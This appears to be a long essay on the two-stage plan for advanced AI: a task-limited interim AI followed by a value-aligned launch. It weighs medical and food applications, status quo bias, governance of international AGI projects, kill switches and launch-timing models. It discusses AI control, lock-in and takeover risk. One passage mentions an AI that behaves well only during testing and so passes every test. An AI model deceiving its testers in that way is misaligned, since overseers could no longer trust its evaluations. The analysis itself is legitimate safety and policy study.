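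A commenter in an online discussion about leaving the future open had argued that, because of the danger of lock-in, we should only fight bad outcomes and not promote any positive vision of the future. But the commenter also saw a problem with this position. A future that stays free leaves torture possible, and permanently abolishing suffering is itself a positive vision that somebody would have to impose. The commenter most dreaded being offered a button that would end suffering but also lock in the commenter's own opinions and tastes about flourishing.

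The button combines two things that people might be able to separate, since a second stage could forbid the worst treatment of any conscious being and leave nearly everything else open. CEV already leans this way, because it requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. But even a narrow ban would settle some contested questions, such as whether a computer program can suffer and whether anyone should stop a lion from eating a zebra alive. People also disagree about whether torture is always wrong. Reducing Suffering notes that many Christians and Muslims have long regarded eternal torture as just. A narrow ban would therefore reduce the dilemma but not remove it, because whoever writes the ban would still have to overrule some people.

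### Asking for a cancer drug

The harm attributed to an interim stage so far includes all the suffering that a value-aligned AI might have ended. Supporters of the two-stage plan can reply that a task-limited AI could end some of it much sooner. It could work on a cure for pancreatic cancer, for example, which people can want without a complete theory of human values.

Operators who want a cancer drug from the AI can ask for a design instead of a finished product, with the molecule's structure, the evidence that it should work and a list of its likely effects on each organ. They can define success by tumour size and patient survival, limit the AI's computing time and have human chemists make the first batch. Arbital lists several research problems that would have to be solved to make such a request safe. One is "mild optimisation", which means getting the AI to do a job well enough without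 pushing for the highest possible score. Another is getting it to prefer solutions that resemble known safe examples. Arbital also suggests an AI that understands matter deeply and human minds very little. This would suit chemistry well but painkillers less so, because they can also change a patient's mood or personality.

Telling the AI what to leave alone is harder. In the discussion on the Arbital page, the defender of task-limited AI proposed that the AI should avoid unnecessary effects and report any large ones it expects, so that people can check them and the AI doesn't have to know which effects count as harm. Paul Christiano doubted that this was easier, because he saw little hope of an AI following an order like "do no harm" without predicting what its user would call a harm. The defender admitted that a naive version could go badly wrong, with the AI reshaping the whole universe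 to minimise its impact.

A cancer drug shows why the problem is difficult. A cured patient may work, vote and have children for another 30 years. The AI has to accept these large effects on the world while avoiding others, such as a river poisoned by the drug's manufacture. People could write down many such distinctions for one drug, and the AI could ask about the rest.

The operators again face contested moral judgements when they choose between drugs. One drug might give patients six more months with constant nausea, while another gives them three comfortable months. Someone also has to decide whether to test the drug on animals, and whether to work first on a common cancer of old age or a rare one that kills children. Hospitals and regulators already make such choices without agreeing on a moral theory, and could continue to. A newer question is whether the AI should be allowed to replace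 animal tests with detailed simulations of patients. A simulated patient accurate enough to test a painkiller might feel the pain. Arbital also treats simulating a human brain accurately as an unsolved problem, since a flawed copy might be psychotic.

Even a perfectly designed drug would not help anyone immediately. Researchers first have to check that it is safe in people, find the right dose and compare it with existing treatments. To learn whether patients survive for five years, they have to wait five years or rely on earlier signs such as shrinking tumours. Emergencies can speed this up. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the publication of the virus's genome, but factories then had to make the doses, and poor countries waited longer than rich ones. An AI could cut the search for a molecule to a day without shortening these later steps much.

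Suppose the trials take eight years and the drug then spreads evenly to all patients over the next ten. The share of the disease's burden that it removes during the interim depends heavily on how long the interim lasts:

| Length of the interim | Share of the disease's burden removed |
|---|---|
| 5 years | none |
| 10 years | 2% |
| 24 years | 46% |
| 100 years | 87% |

Giving a narrow system bounded tasks is therefore a good answer to the complaint that a century-long interim would leave the sick to suffer, but a poor answer if the wait is five or ten years. Drugs that save lives also reduce the number of people who die before the second stage, which makes a longer wait easier to justify. A value-aligned AI might need trials and factories too, so launching one directly wouldn't bring immediate relief either.

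The main obstacle to relieving poverty and untreated pain is often delivery. A task-limited AI could design a cheaper painkiller or a hardier crop. But it could not make a government spend money on rural clinics unless its operators used it to influence governments, which is much more dangerous than using it to design a molecule.

The danger also grows with the number of jobs the AI is given. An AI that can design a drug to kill cancer cells probably has much of the knowledge needed to design a poison, and each new field adds abilities that somebody could misuse. The operators would have to choose which disease to cure first, and they could ask for money or political support in return. Most of their reasons for adding another job would be good, so they would find it hard to stop.

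If each job carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of an irreversible accident or abuse, the chance of completing 100 jobs without either would be about 90%. After about 180 jobs, the accumulated risk would cancel the benefit of an interim that raised the chance of a successful launch from 50% to 60%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but it shows why the operators should choose a few tasks that relieve a great deal of suffering and refuse most others.

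### Meat without animals

Cheap meat grown without animals would be one of the best candidates. The operators could specify its taste, nutrients, safety and price without taking a position on the moral standing of chickens. A shopper who doesn't care about chickens might still buy it because it costs less. If enough people did, farms would raise fewer animals, even without agreement on animal rights.

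But the side effects would be large. Williams used the change to a vegan society as an example of a costly transition. In the United States alone, half a million workers in meat processing would need new jobs, and farmers would have to switch from feed crops to vegetables. Regulators would have to approve the new meat, and companies would have to build factories to make it. Some people would refuse to eat it, and farmers would lobby against it. An operator who had spent years on the product might be tempted to use the AI to win the political fight as well.

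Cheap cultured meat could end most factory farming without changing what people think of animals. If the builders of the second-stage AI then extrapolated the wishes of people who had never cared about chickens, the AI might treat simulating billions of them as acceptable. But people who no longer depend on farms may find it easier to admit that farming was cruel. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, so people focused on reducing suffering have reason to want moral argument to continue alongside the new technology.

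Reducing wild animal suffering is much less suited to a bounded task, because it has no natural end point and people who care about animals disagree about what it means. *Reducing Suffering* imagines an animal advocate called Anthony, who persuades a woman called Briana to care about animal suffering. She concludes that the wilderness contains more misery than anyone can cure and campaigns to eliminate the wilderness, which horrifies him. A task-limited AI could perhaps vaccinate foxes against rabies, since Anthony and Briana would probably both accept that. But the two-stage plan postpones decisions like the choice between their visions of nature, and most wild animals would go on living and dying as they do now until somebody made that choice.

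## The objection that waiting favours present arrangements

An AI ordered to keep the world safe and otherwise leave it alone needs a baseline against which to measure change. The obvious choice is the world as it is today, with its particular distribution of wealth and power and its laws that protect some beings and ignore others. Critics can therefore object that an interim stage isn't neutral, because it uses an extremely powerful technology to preserve an arrangement that suits some people far better than others.

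### What counts as disruption

In an online discussion about using a task-limited AI to end the acute risk period, one commenter wrote a sample command in which the user asks for the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future while "minimizing disruption to the current world order / status quo". The user also asks the AI to interpret the request as the user intends.

Suppose the AI compares the world with how it was on the day of the command. If a dictatorship then holds its first free election, an AI that minimised all change would try to stop the vote. Presumably the user only wants the AI to limit the changes it causes itself, so the comparison should be with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. But in that case somebody else's AI might have killed everyone, so saving the world would count as an enormous disruption. The user probably has in mind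 how history would have gone if nobody could build a dangerous AI. Someone has to imagine that history because it doesn't exist, and the last part of the command leaves this to the user's intentions.

The user also has to choose between preserving rules and preserving outcomes, because an interim that left every property law unchanged could still end with a much more unequal world. If the owners of a fortune earn 5% a year and reinvest all of it while wages grow by 2%, the ratio of the fortune to a typical wage doubles in about 24 years and grows 18-fold in a century.

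This baseline most benefits people whose position depends on little changing, such as ruling families, large landowners and the governments of powerful countries. Many people with ordinary comfortable lives also benefit, because they have a lot to lose from an upheaval. The losers include political prisoners, stateless people, the very poor, animals on factory farms, and old and sick people who won't survive the wait. The AI's user changes position most of all, because no government today has the power to shut down every other AI project. The present world order therefore continues, but with a new authority above it.

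There is still a good reason to give such a command. An operator who used the AI to redistribute land or overthrow dictators would be imposing her own idea of justice on billions of people who couldn't resist. The commenters were discussing Wei Dai's worry that AI might give people power faster than they could develop morally. An order to disrupt as little as possible limits how much depends on the operator's morals, but it doesn't make her neutral. If a rich family seized a village's fields 50 years ago, an operator who refuses to get involved leaves the fields with the family.

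Direct launch might treat the villagers much better. An AI that followed something like CEV would presumably not give a landowner's wishes extra weight for his wealth, so waiting would postpone a large gain in the villagers' influence. However, this assumes that the launch succeeds. If a company or an army rushed out an AI that served its owners, the villagers could permanently lose their claim to the fields.

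### Would we switch it off?

People may find an interim stage reasonable partly because it resembles the life they already know. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. One of their examples is a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered everyone the same six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with the reliable supply, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

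The bias may come partly from a stronger reaction to losses than to missed gains. In an experiment about a disease that threatens 600 people, 72% of subjects preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 to a gamble with the same expected result. When the researchers described the same programme as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% preferred it. Deaths during an interim are easy to think of as missed rescues, whereas deaths from a failed launch are obviously losses.

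Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test to detect status quo bias. If someone thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, we can ask her whether lowering it would be good. If she says no, she has to believe that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. That would be quite a coincidence, and if she can't explain it, we have reason to suspect bias. There can be good reasons to keep things as they are. The United States might reasonably decide that switching to the metric system would cost too much, and a change might also risk losses that outweigh its likely gains.

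Nobody can apply the test directly to the interim, because the amount of value-aligned AI is already zero and can't go lower. But we can imagine a different status quo, in which people launched a value-aligned AI 30 years ago. It has cured most diseases, and nobody has found anything wrong with it. A committee now proposes switching it off for 24 years so that humanity can reflect on whether it has the right aims, although deaths would climb back towards 62 million a year. Hardly anyone would vote for this. A supporter of the interim then has to explain why the same deaths are acceptable when nobody has launched the AI yet.

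A defender of waiting can reply that an AI with 30 years of good behaviour is much safer than one with a 50% chance of success. A closer comparison is an AI that has been running for one day and has an even chance of killing everyone tomorrow because of a hidden flaw. People can safely switch it off and relaunch it in 24 years with a 60% chance of success. Many of those who would keep the older AI would surely switch this one off. Hospitals and farms would also have come to depend on the older AI, so switching it off would do damage that delaying a launch wouldn't. And if people could switch off such an AI after 30 years, launching it would have been reversible, and much of the case for waiting would disappear.

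These answers work for someone who wants to wait because a later launch would be safer, but not for someone who mainly wants a better future. Suppose the older AI is perfectly safe, but its aims are so limited that the future will reach only 10% of its potential value. If people switched it off and reflected for twenty-four years, they could raise this to 20% and relaunch it without any risk. Anyone who accepts an interim for this gain in quality should also be willing to switch the AI off, apart from the damage that the shutdown itself would do. If they refuse even when that damage is small, their support for the interim may depend on whether the AI is already running.

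Bostrom and Ord warned that their test gives a less definite answer when the change is very large, because a wide range of possibilities is more likely to contain the best one. Few changes would be larger than launching a superintelligence. A later critic argued that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognised, and that they overlooked one way of meeting the burden of proof.

Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is more useful for judging smaller steps. In their example, a chemical in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and a permanent gene therapy exactly offsets the damage. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which will make people more intelligent than they were originally. Nobody would add new poison to the water to prevent this. This suggests the therapy would have been a good idea even without the chemical.

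The same reasoning supports using a task-limited AI to design a cancer drug. If pollution raised cancer rates, people would want the drug and wouldn't withdraw it once the air was clean, so they have reason to want it now. But if the only remedy for the pollution were to launch an AI with a 50% chance of killing everyone, most people would put up with the pollution, and the argument would fail at its first step. Status quo bias therefore better explains leaving a safe, task-limited AI idle than delaying a risky launch.

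### Withholding help and preventing it

The reversal test compares only consequences, so it leaves out the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Psychologists have found that people sometimes prefer harm caused by inaction to lesser harm caused by action. Bostrom and Ord mention this "omission bias" as a possible source of status quo bias. However, many moral philosophers think the distinction is real, and that causing a death is harder to justify than failing to prevent one.

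Suppose a project's AI could design a cancer drug in a week, but the operators leave it idle and a patient dies. They have allowed her death, which may still be seriously wrong if helping would have been easy and safe, just as it is wrong to walk past a child drowning in a shallow pond. Now suppose that another company's AI is about to find the drug, and the project shuts that AI down. If the patient dies, the operators have done more than allow her death, because they stopped someone else from saving her.

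An interim depends on stopping other people's AIs, including any that could have saved lives, so it is too simple to say that the people who die during it die of natural causes. The operators' best defence is that the AIs they stop might kill everyone. Similarly, it might be right to hold back a lifeguard whose boat had an even chance of running down everyone in the water, even though the swimmer he was trying to save would drown. But a project that shut down a safe medical AI to protect its monopoly, or because inspecting it was too much trouble, could not use this defence.

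Shutting down the alternatives also gives the operators a stronger duty to help. Someone who closes every other hospital in a town can't treat her own as a private matter. The duty has limits, because each new task given to the AI could create new dangers and temptations to abuse it. Still, the operators would owe the people they turned away a better reason than wanting to leave the world as it is.

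### A static world and its government

One of the economist Robin Hanson's arguments against the long reflection was that irreversible change is normal. Many people make small choices that push in the same direction, and within a few decades these can add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing this for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, so he thought it would need a world government, whereas Ord had hoped to keep binding international rules to a bare minimum.

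Hanson also predicted that people would get used to a static world of moral debate, and that many would come to see it as proper or even ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. If ten groups all have to agree, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, all ten will agree only about 35% of the time. With 20 groups, the figure falls to about 12%. Repeated votes might eventually succeed, but not if the groups that like the static world become more attached to it every year.

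The two-stage plan restricts less than the full long reflection. It needs to stop dangerous AI, but it can let people pass laws, have children and invent other things. Hanson's own contrast suggests that preventing one kind of disaster would be much less intrusive than preventing all irreversible change. One reader suggested that even a long reflection could allow changes that are hard to reverse and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse. The reply was that almost nothing short of extinction is strictly irreversible, so somebody has to decide how hard to reverse a change must be before it is forbidden. Another reader pointed out that most human societies changed very slowly before the Industrial Revolution. This makes a static world easier to sustain, but also harder to end.

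Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, objected that people would have to make some of the most important decisions before they had reflected on them. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war, for example, might require a global government or a single country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Whether to create such an order is the kind of question a long reflection is meant to answer, and so is whether to give one project the power to stop every other AI. But a direct launch would settle far more questions in advance, and a new political order is probably easier to replace than a superintelligence.

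Stocker also doubted that 500 generations would sacrifice their own interests for a future none of them would see. He quoted the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who refused to condemn living people to hold up a floor for others to dance on one day. Anyone who expected others to break the agreement would have less reason to keep it, so only authoritarian institutions could maintain it. The philosophers conducting the long reflection might not be impartial, and might defend whatever their society depended on, as Aristotle defended slavery. Stocker also suggested that they might never want to stop if they enjoyed the work.

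He thought the best reply was that advanced computers could finish the reflection in days. But people would first have to build those computers and decide what to ask them, and he suspected this would itself be a kind of long reflection. His objection about sacrifice is much weaker against an interim of 20 years, because most of the people making the sacrifice would live to see the result.

A critic writing as Larks argued that people in a static world might be worse at moral thinking. Hunters who believe false things about animals go hungry, and companies that misunderstand their customers lose money. Larks thought pressures like these teach people to reason carefully and weed out some bad ideas. Without them, an idea might spread because it is fun to believe or because its supporters shame dissenters. If the economy stopped growing, one group could get richer only at another's expense,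 and people would use moral arguments mainly to claim a larger share. Larks concluded that reflection should happen alongside economic growth and space settlement, not before them.

Larks admitted that supporters of the long reflection don't clearly call for an end to growth, and the two-stage plan doesn't require one. Competition also probably doesn't improve people's morals much, since it has rewarded conquest and slave labour as well as accurate beliefs. The objection matters more if the operators try to control ever more of the economy in the name of safety. They might stop some dangerous inventions, but also the experiments from which people could learn how they want to live.

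### How a pause could last forever

Some of these critics had in mind a reflection lasting centuries, but a much shorter interim could also fail to end. Bostrom warned in 2026 that people might introduce a brief pause and then let it become a permanent ban, perhaps without ever deciding to. He compared this to a swimmer who is determined to go in but keeps putting off getting into the cold water. In the same way, people might postpone the launch each time the date arrives.

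The launch could be delayed repeatedly even if nobody was inconsistent. Suppose the officials in charge are healthy 45-year-olds with a 97% chance of living another ten years. If ten more years of work would make success certain, waiting improves their own chance of reaching the good future as long as the present chance of success is below 97%. Very old people would want to launch much sooner, but they may have no say. Ten years later, another group of healthy 45-year-olds may be in charge. Waiting can't keep adding safety forever, because the chance of success can't exceed 100%, but the new officials may set a stricter standard or expect another decade of work to bring the certainty that the last one didn't.

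Competition usually limits this kind of delay. If a leading company pauses, its rivals catch up, and the pause ends even if no one decides to end it. Bostrom thought endless delay was a greater danger when a single project or an international body controlled the timing. A strict worldwide ban would stop AI development everywhere, and he expected a ban to last longer if it came from a political movement that made the idea of superintelligence shameful. This is a serious problem for the two-stage plan, which makes the interim safe by removing the rivals who would otherwise end it.

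If an interim that ends as planned raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, a one-in-six chance that it never ends cancels the gain. This calculation gives a permanent interim no value, which is roughly right for someone who mainly cares about what humanity could do with the galaxies. Others may value it more. One of Hanson's readers thought even an endless reflection would be better than destruction by AI, and people alive today would still have the rest of their ordinary lives.

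### Soares on leaving the future open

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, agrees that nobody should use a task-limited AI to decide how the future goes. But he argues that a small group able to prevent a catastrophe should do so, then hand the larger questions to a process that allows people's morals to improve. He asks his readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their own morals in place 2,000 years ago. Any modern society that did the same would be making a similar mistake.

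This is a strong reply to the complaint about present arrangements. An interim might leave an unjust land law in force for another 24 years, but a hurried launch could build the attitudes behind that law into an AI that runs the world for millions of years. The reply is weaker against someone who wants to launch CEV, because CEV is supposed to follow what people would want after their views had improved. Soares himself regards CEV as one way to avoid imposing today's opinions. The reply then depends on whether people could build CEV correctly in a hurry, since a mistake might preserve present values by accident.

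Soares is fairly optimistic about what people would do during the interim stage. He says that every serious alignment researcher he knows of wants to avoid controlling the future, and that anyone competent enough to end the acute risk period would probably also see the danger of keeping power. He adds that most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their current morals. These are mainly reasons to trust a particular group of researchers. The physicists who built the first atomic bombs did not get to decide how they were used, and a government that took over an AGI project might not share its researchers' intentions.

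### An interim that permits reform

MacAskill's concept of viatopia describes in more detail what such a process would need. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) compares it to higher ground from which people lost in the wilderness can see where to go next. Material abundance, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war would help a society whatever its goals. MacAskill also wants viatopia to keep many futures possible and to arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time.

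Viatopia is a much better aim than minimal disruption, because it doesn't treat today's distribution as something to preserve. Reaching it would take large changes, particularly for the poor. But using the AI to make them would give the operators more chances to abuse their power. They could reduce this danger by leaving most reforms to ordinary politics. The AI would then have to ignore elections, strikes and new laws unless they risked causing a catastrophe. People would be free to change the world, though those with the most power today would still have an advantage.

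MacAskill also wants these arrangements to be hard to overturn, and he gives no date on which they should end. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* reports his comparison with the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a way of making decisions and left room for experiments. The example also shows the problem with protecting a process. The people who wrote the Constitution represented neither slaves nor women, and they barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. Later generations could amend the document, but slavery ended only after a civil war.

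*AGI and World Government* deals more directly with the danger that an interim stage becomes permanent, according to the summary in Forethought's *Article Series*. It argues that the first project to build AGI could gradually turn into a world government, so a group of democratic countries should run the project under explicitly temporary rules. Countries outside the group should receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. The benefits would give some of those who lose out under the present distribution a share in what the AI produces.

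Temporary rules have worked before. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes how the United States and its partners set up Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite system. The interim agreements gave the US 60.1% of the votes, but they also committed everyone to negotiate a permanent arrangement later. Those negotiations began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. That is encouraging, but satellites didn't give the United States the power to overrule every other country, and a government that controlled the only AGI would find it much easier to break its promise to negotiate.

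MacAskill's preferred version of an international AGI project shows how much the voting rules matter. He set it out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) and calls it work in progress. According to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the US would have 52% of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, while major ones would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. If ending the interim counted as an ordinary decision, the US could therefore end it alone. If it counted as a major one, the US could block it forever, because the other members together would have only 48%. Forethought presents the chance to entrench American dominance in AI as a reason for the US to join. An agreement may be impossible without that incentive, but such entrenchment is what people who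 object to present arrangements are worried about.

An end date would help only if people chose carefully what should end on it. If the date forced a launch, they would have to launch the AI even if it wasn't ready. If it lifted the ban on other AIs, the acute risk period would begin again. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose has no fixed end date, so it avoids both problems, but somebody would have to judge when building superintelligence has become safe. They acknowledge that their agreement would give up some of AI's benefits and create some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think that risk is smaller than on the present course.

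Putting the end date on the operators' authority would be safer. They would have to hand over control after, say, five years unless a broad vote renewed their mandate, and explain publicly why they had not yet launched. The vote should include people who lose by waiting, since a council of healthy officials from rich countries might always find another five years reasonable. Somebody would still need the power to remove operators who refused to leave. MacAskill's design gives the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches in the project's data centres. However, using them could also shut down the world's protection against other AIs, so the operators might reasonably expect nobody to use them.

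## How long an interim is worth having

A council that votes every five years on whether to continue the interim needs a way to tell when waiting is no longer worthwhile. The break-even limits from earlier sections don't help with this, because if 24 years is the longest wait that leaves people no worse off than direct launch, the best wait is shorter. People who agree on having an interim can still disagree about its length by a factor of thousands. Much of that disagreement comes from how fast they think a launch becomes safer and how fast waiting destroys what they care about.

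### When to stop waiting

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which Bostrom describes as a minimalist timing model, reduces the choice to these two numbers. Let q(t) be the chance that a launch succeeds if people have waited t years, and let h be the hazard during the wait. The chance of getting through t years safely is e^(−ht), so the overall chance of success is

P(t) = e^(−ht) × q(t).

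Another year of waiting shrinks e^(−ht) by a proportion h and raises q(t) by a proportion q′(t)/q(t), where q′(t) is the yearly increase in q. Waiting therefore pays as long as

q′(t)/q(t) > h.

If a launch today has a 50% chance of success and the hazard is 1% a year, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than half a percentage point. Once the chance reaches 90%, another year has to add more than 0.9 points with much less risk left to remove, so waiting eventually stops being worthwhile.

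Suppose the risk of a failed launch starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current level each year, to 45%, then 40.5%, and so on. If r is the rate of that fall (about 0.105 in continuous time), people should launch once the remaining risk drops to h/(h + r). That gives these results:

| Yearly hazard | Best wait | Risk of failure at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's death rate) | 9 years | 19% |
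| 0.75% (actual death rate) | 19 years | 7% |
| 0.1% | 38 years | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 59 years | 0.09% |
| One in five billion (loss of galaxies only) | 184 years | almost none |

On a person-affecting view, the hazard is the death rate, because people who die before the launch miss the good future just as those killed by a catastrophe do. On an impersonal view, only irrecoverable losses count, so the hazard is much smaller. But cutting the hazard to a tenth adds only about 22 years to the optimal wait. Even someone who thinks the interim is perfectly safe and cares only about the loss of galaxies should launch after less than two centuries, because by then there is hardly any risk left to remove.

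Waiting many centuries is best only if learning is slow and the world is very safe. If the risk falls by only 1% a year and the annual hazard is 0.1%, the best wait is about 170 years. If the risk falls by 0.1% a year and the annual hazard is 0.001%, the best wait is nearly 4,000 years. A defender of a very long reflection therefore has to believe that people would still be learning important things after a thousand years, and that hardly anything could go wrong in the meantime.

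The same rule applies if a longer interim would make the future better as well as safer, but people should then add the yearly percentage growth in quality to the growth in the chance of success and compare the total with the hazard. A government that feels threatened may want to launch much sooner than humanity as a whole should. Suppose humanity faces a hazard of 0.1% a year, but one government sees a 1% chance each year that a war will destroy it. If the risk of a failed launch falls by 10% a year, humanity should wait until that risk is below 1%, but the government would launch at nearly 9%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 5% could then do harm, because the government would launch at once instead of waiting longer.

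The rule can also mislead people if progress comes in bursts. If safety research has stalled but would speed up next year, when researchers get a better system to study, people who follow the rule today will launch just before the most useful year of the wait.

### What a high death rate does to short waits

Bostrom uses the same trade-off to find the best launch date for people alive now, but he also counts the years they live while they wait. If the yearly death rate is m0 before a launch and m1 after a successful one, and the risk of failure starts at p0 and falls at rate r, a person's expected remaining years are

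(1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt))/m1.

The part before the plus sign is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The rest is the chance of reaching the launch, multiplied by its chance of success and by the average length of life afterwards. The best wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)],

or zero if the logarithm is negative. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, this gives 9.4 years instead of 9.1. The years people live during the wait make little difference because 1,400 years of life after the launch matter so much more.

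Bostrom's model makes a wait of a few years look about three times as harmful as it is, because it assumes a constant death rate of one in 40 a year. That rate gives the right average lifespan, but it gives a 20-year-old the same chance of dying this year as an 80-year-old. With eight billion people, 200 million would die in the first year, more than three times the actual number. Over five years, nearly 12% of people would die, compared with less than 4% at today's rate.

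Putting the actual rate of 0.75% into the formula lengthens the best wait for every speed of safety progress:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait at a death rate of 2.5% | Best wait at a death rate of 0.75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 26 years |
| 5% | 9 years | 29 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |

All rows assume an initial risk of 50%. The longest waits in the last column are somewhat too long, because the people alive now will grow older and die at a higher rate. If their death rate had risen to 1% by then, the 20 years in the middle row would fall to about 17.

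Bostrom found that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. Fast progress soon finishes the safety work, and with slow progress, waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile. The actual death rate is lower than the one in his model, which changes both what counts as slow and the risk below which people should launch immediately. If the risk falls by 10% a year, that threshold is about 19% in his model but 6% at the actual death rate.

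Individuals would also choose very different waits, which an average doesn't show. An 80-year-old woman with a 40% chance of living another ten years has a risk of death of about 9% a year. If she cares only about her own chance of reaching the good future, her best wait is about eight months. If her 20-year-old grandson's yearly risk of death reaches 0.3% by his late forties, his best wait is about 27 years.

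### Discounting and caution

Some people care less about a year of life the further away it is, even apart from the chance that they will die first. Bostrom found that such discounting delays the best launch date if life after the launch is no better than life now, because the extra centuries of life count for less while the danger of dying at the launch counts for nearly as much as before. If life afterwards is much better, discounting can make the best launch date earlier, because an impatient person also dislikes waiting for the improvement.

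With a death rate of 2.5% and a 50% launch risk that falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years if a successful launch leaves the quality of life unchanged. If success makes life twice as good, the same discount rate shortens the best wait from 9.2 to 6.7 years. Further improvements in the quality of life change the wait by less and less. However good life would be after a success, someone with this discount rate should not launch immediately if the risk is above about 34%.

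Most people also dislike gambling with their lives. Bostrom's more cautious models reflect this by having the value of a life rise with its length only to the power of 0.74. If life becomes twice as good, this lengthens the wait from under seven years to a little over eight. He concluded that even substantial caution does not radically change the results. But the exponent comes from research on ordinary lifespans, and nobody has observed how people choose between 40 years and 1,400.

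### A burst of progress, then a slow tail

Safety research is unlikely to advance at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems, and they don't know which designs will matter. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once they can examine an actual AGI, run it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the pre-AGI rate, and very slow progress from then on.

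In many of the cases he tested, the best pause after AGI becomes available lasts months or a few years. It is often worth waiting for the windfall, but seldom for the slow progress that follows. If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, they should sometimes speed up to get the windfall sooner. In one case where AGI would normally arrive after five years, the best launch date was 1.3 years from the start.

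These results assume the high death rate. Suppose the risk is 50% on the day AGI arrives, halves within three months, halves again over the next year and then falls by 10% a year. By Binder's rule, people should launch after 15 months if the death rate is 2.5%. If it is 0.75%, they should wait just over seven years, provided the risk keeps falling by 10% a year for that long. The advice to pause only briefly therefore depends on a simplifying assumption about the death rate, though even the longer wait is far less than a century.

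### Letting tests set the date

People could also choose a launch rule instead of a launch date. In another version of Bostrom's model, nobody knows how dangerous the AI is. When AGI first exists, the chance that launching it would be catastrophic is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the AI each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its actual risk then.

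The average risk is 50% at the start and 40% by the time of the first test. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the estimate to about 24% and a failure raises it to about 64%. These tests usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but several failures in a row are strong evidence of a very dangerous system. People who launch after a run of passes and keep working after failures do better on average than people who fix a date in advance, sometimes by launching sooner and sometimes by launching at a lower risk.

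The improvement was small, which Bostrom attributed largely to his assumption that tests are rare and not very sensitive. But he also assumed that a dangerous AI fails tests in proportion to its danger, whereas an AI that behaved well only during testing would pass every time. He also pointed out that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results, which matters for the council and its five-yearly vote.

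### How an interim differs from a pause

In the pause that Bostrom models, an AGI exists but nobody has deployed it widely. In a two-stage plan, people have already put a task-limited AI to work, which adds a risk at the start. If that AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster as soon as people use it, every later chance of success falls by a fifth. This can be a reason not to begin an interim, but it doesn't affect the best length of one that has begun safely, because this initial risk is the same however long people then wait.

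Technical knowledge may also come in two bursts, though moral argument may not advance in bursts at all. Researchers who study a task-limited AI can learn a lot about making an AI follow orders and stay within limits. They may learn less about building one that chooses its own aims well, and may need a second system to examine before they can learn some of it. A project that stopped waiting as soon as progress with the task-limited AI slowed could miss the second burst.

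The most important difference is that a task-limited AI can change the death rate. Bostrom considered a case in which people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Waiting fifty years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now, because the risk in the last 45 years would be a tenth as high. Under Binder's rule, if the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, cutting the death rate from 0.75% to 0.075% a year lengthens the best wait from 19 to about 40 years.

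Bostrom's own results changed less when he lowered the death rate to one in 1,400, because most of the safety gains came early and a 3% discount rate made people impatient even when few were dying. With a 1.5% discount rate, waits became longer, especially when the initial risk was very high. When he doubled the death rate instead, the best pauses became only modestly shorter. He thought a sudden change in the death rate around the arrival of AGI was more likely to be a rise than a fall, because new weapons and political turmoil could spread quickly, whereas treatments need long trials.

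The danger may also grow during the interim. Bostrom noted that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI would leap forward when the pause ended, or ordinary computers might eventually become powerful enough to run dangerous systems. A project trying to control AI would then have more and more machines to watch. If the hazard rises from 0.1% to 1% a year, people should end the interim once the yearly growth in the chance of success falls below 1%, even if they had planned to wait much longer.

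### Jones and Houlden

Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) studies a related question in economics. As Bostrom summarizes it, a utilitarian planner has an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year, and must decide how long to keep it running. People in this model bear a danger for as long as they use the AI, rather than until they launch it, as in Binder's model.

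How long an interim is worth having depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. If a second million dollars does a person almost no good, growth soon stops being worth the risk, especially since people have more to lose as their lives improve. But if the AI also lowers death rates, the planner should accept a much greater total risk, because extra years of life remain valuable to people who are already rich.

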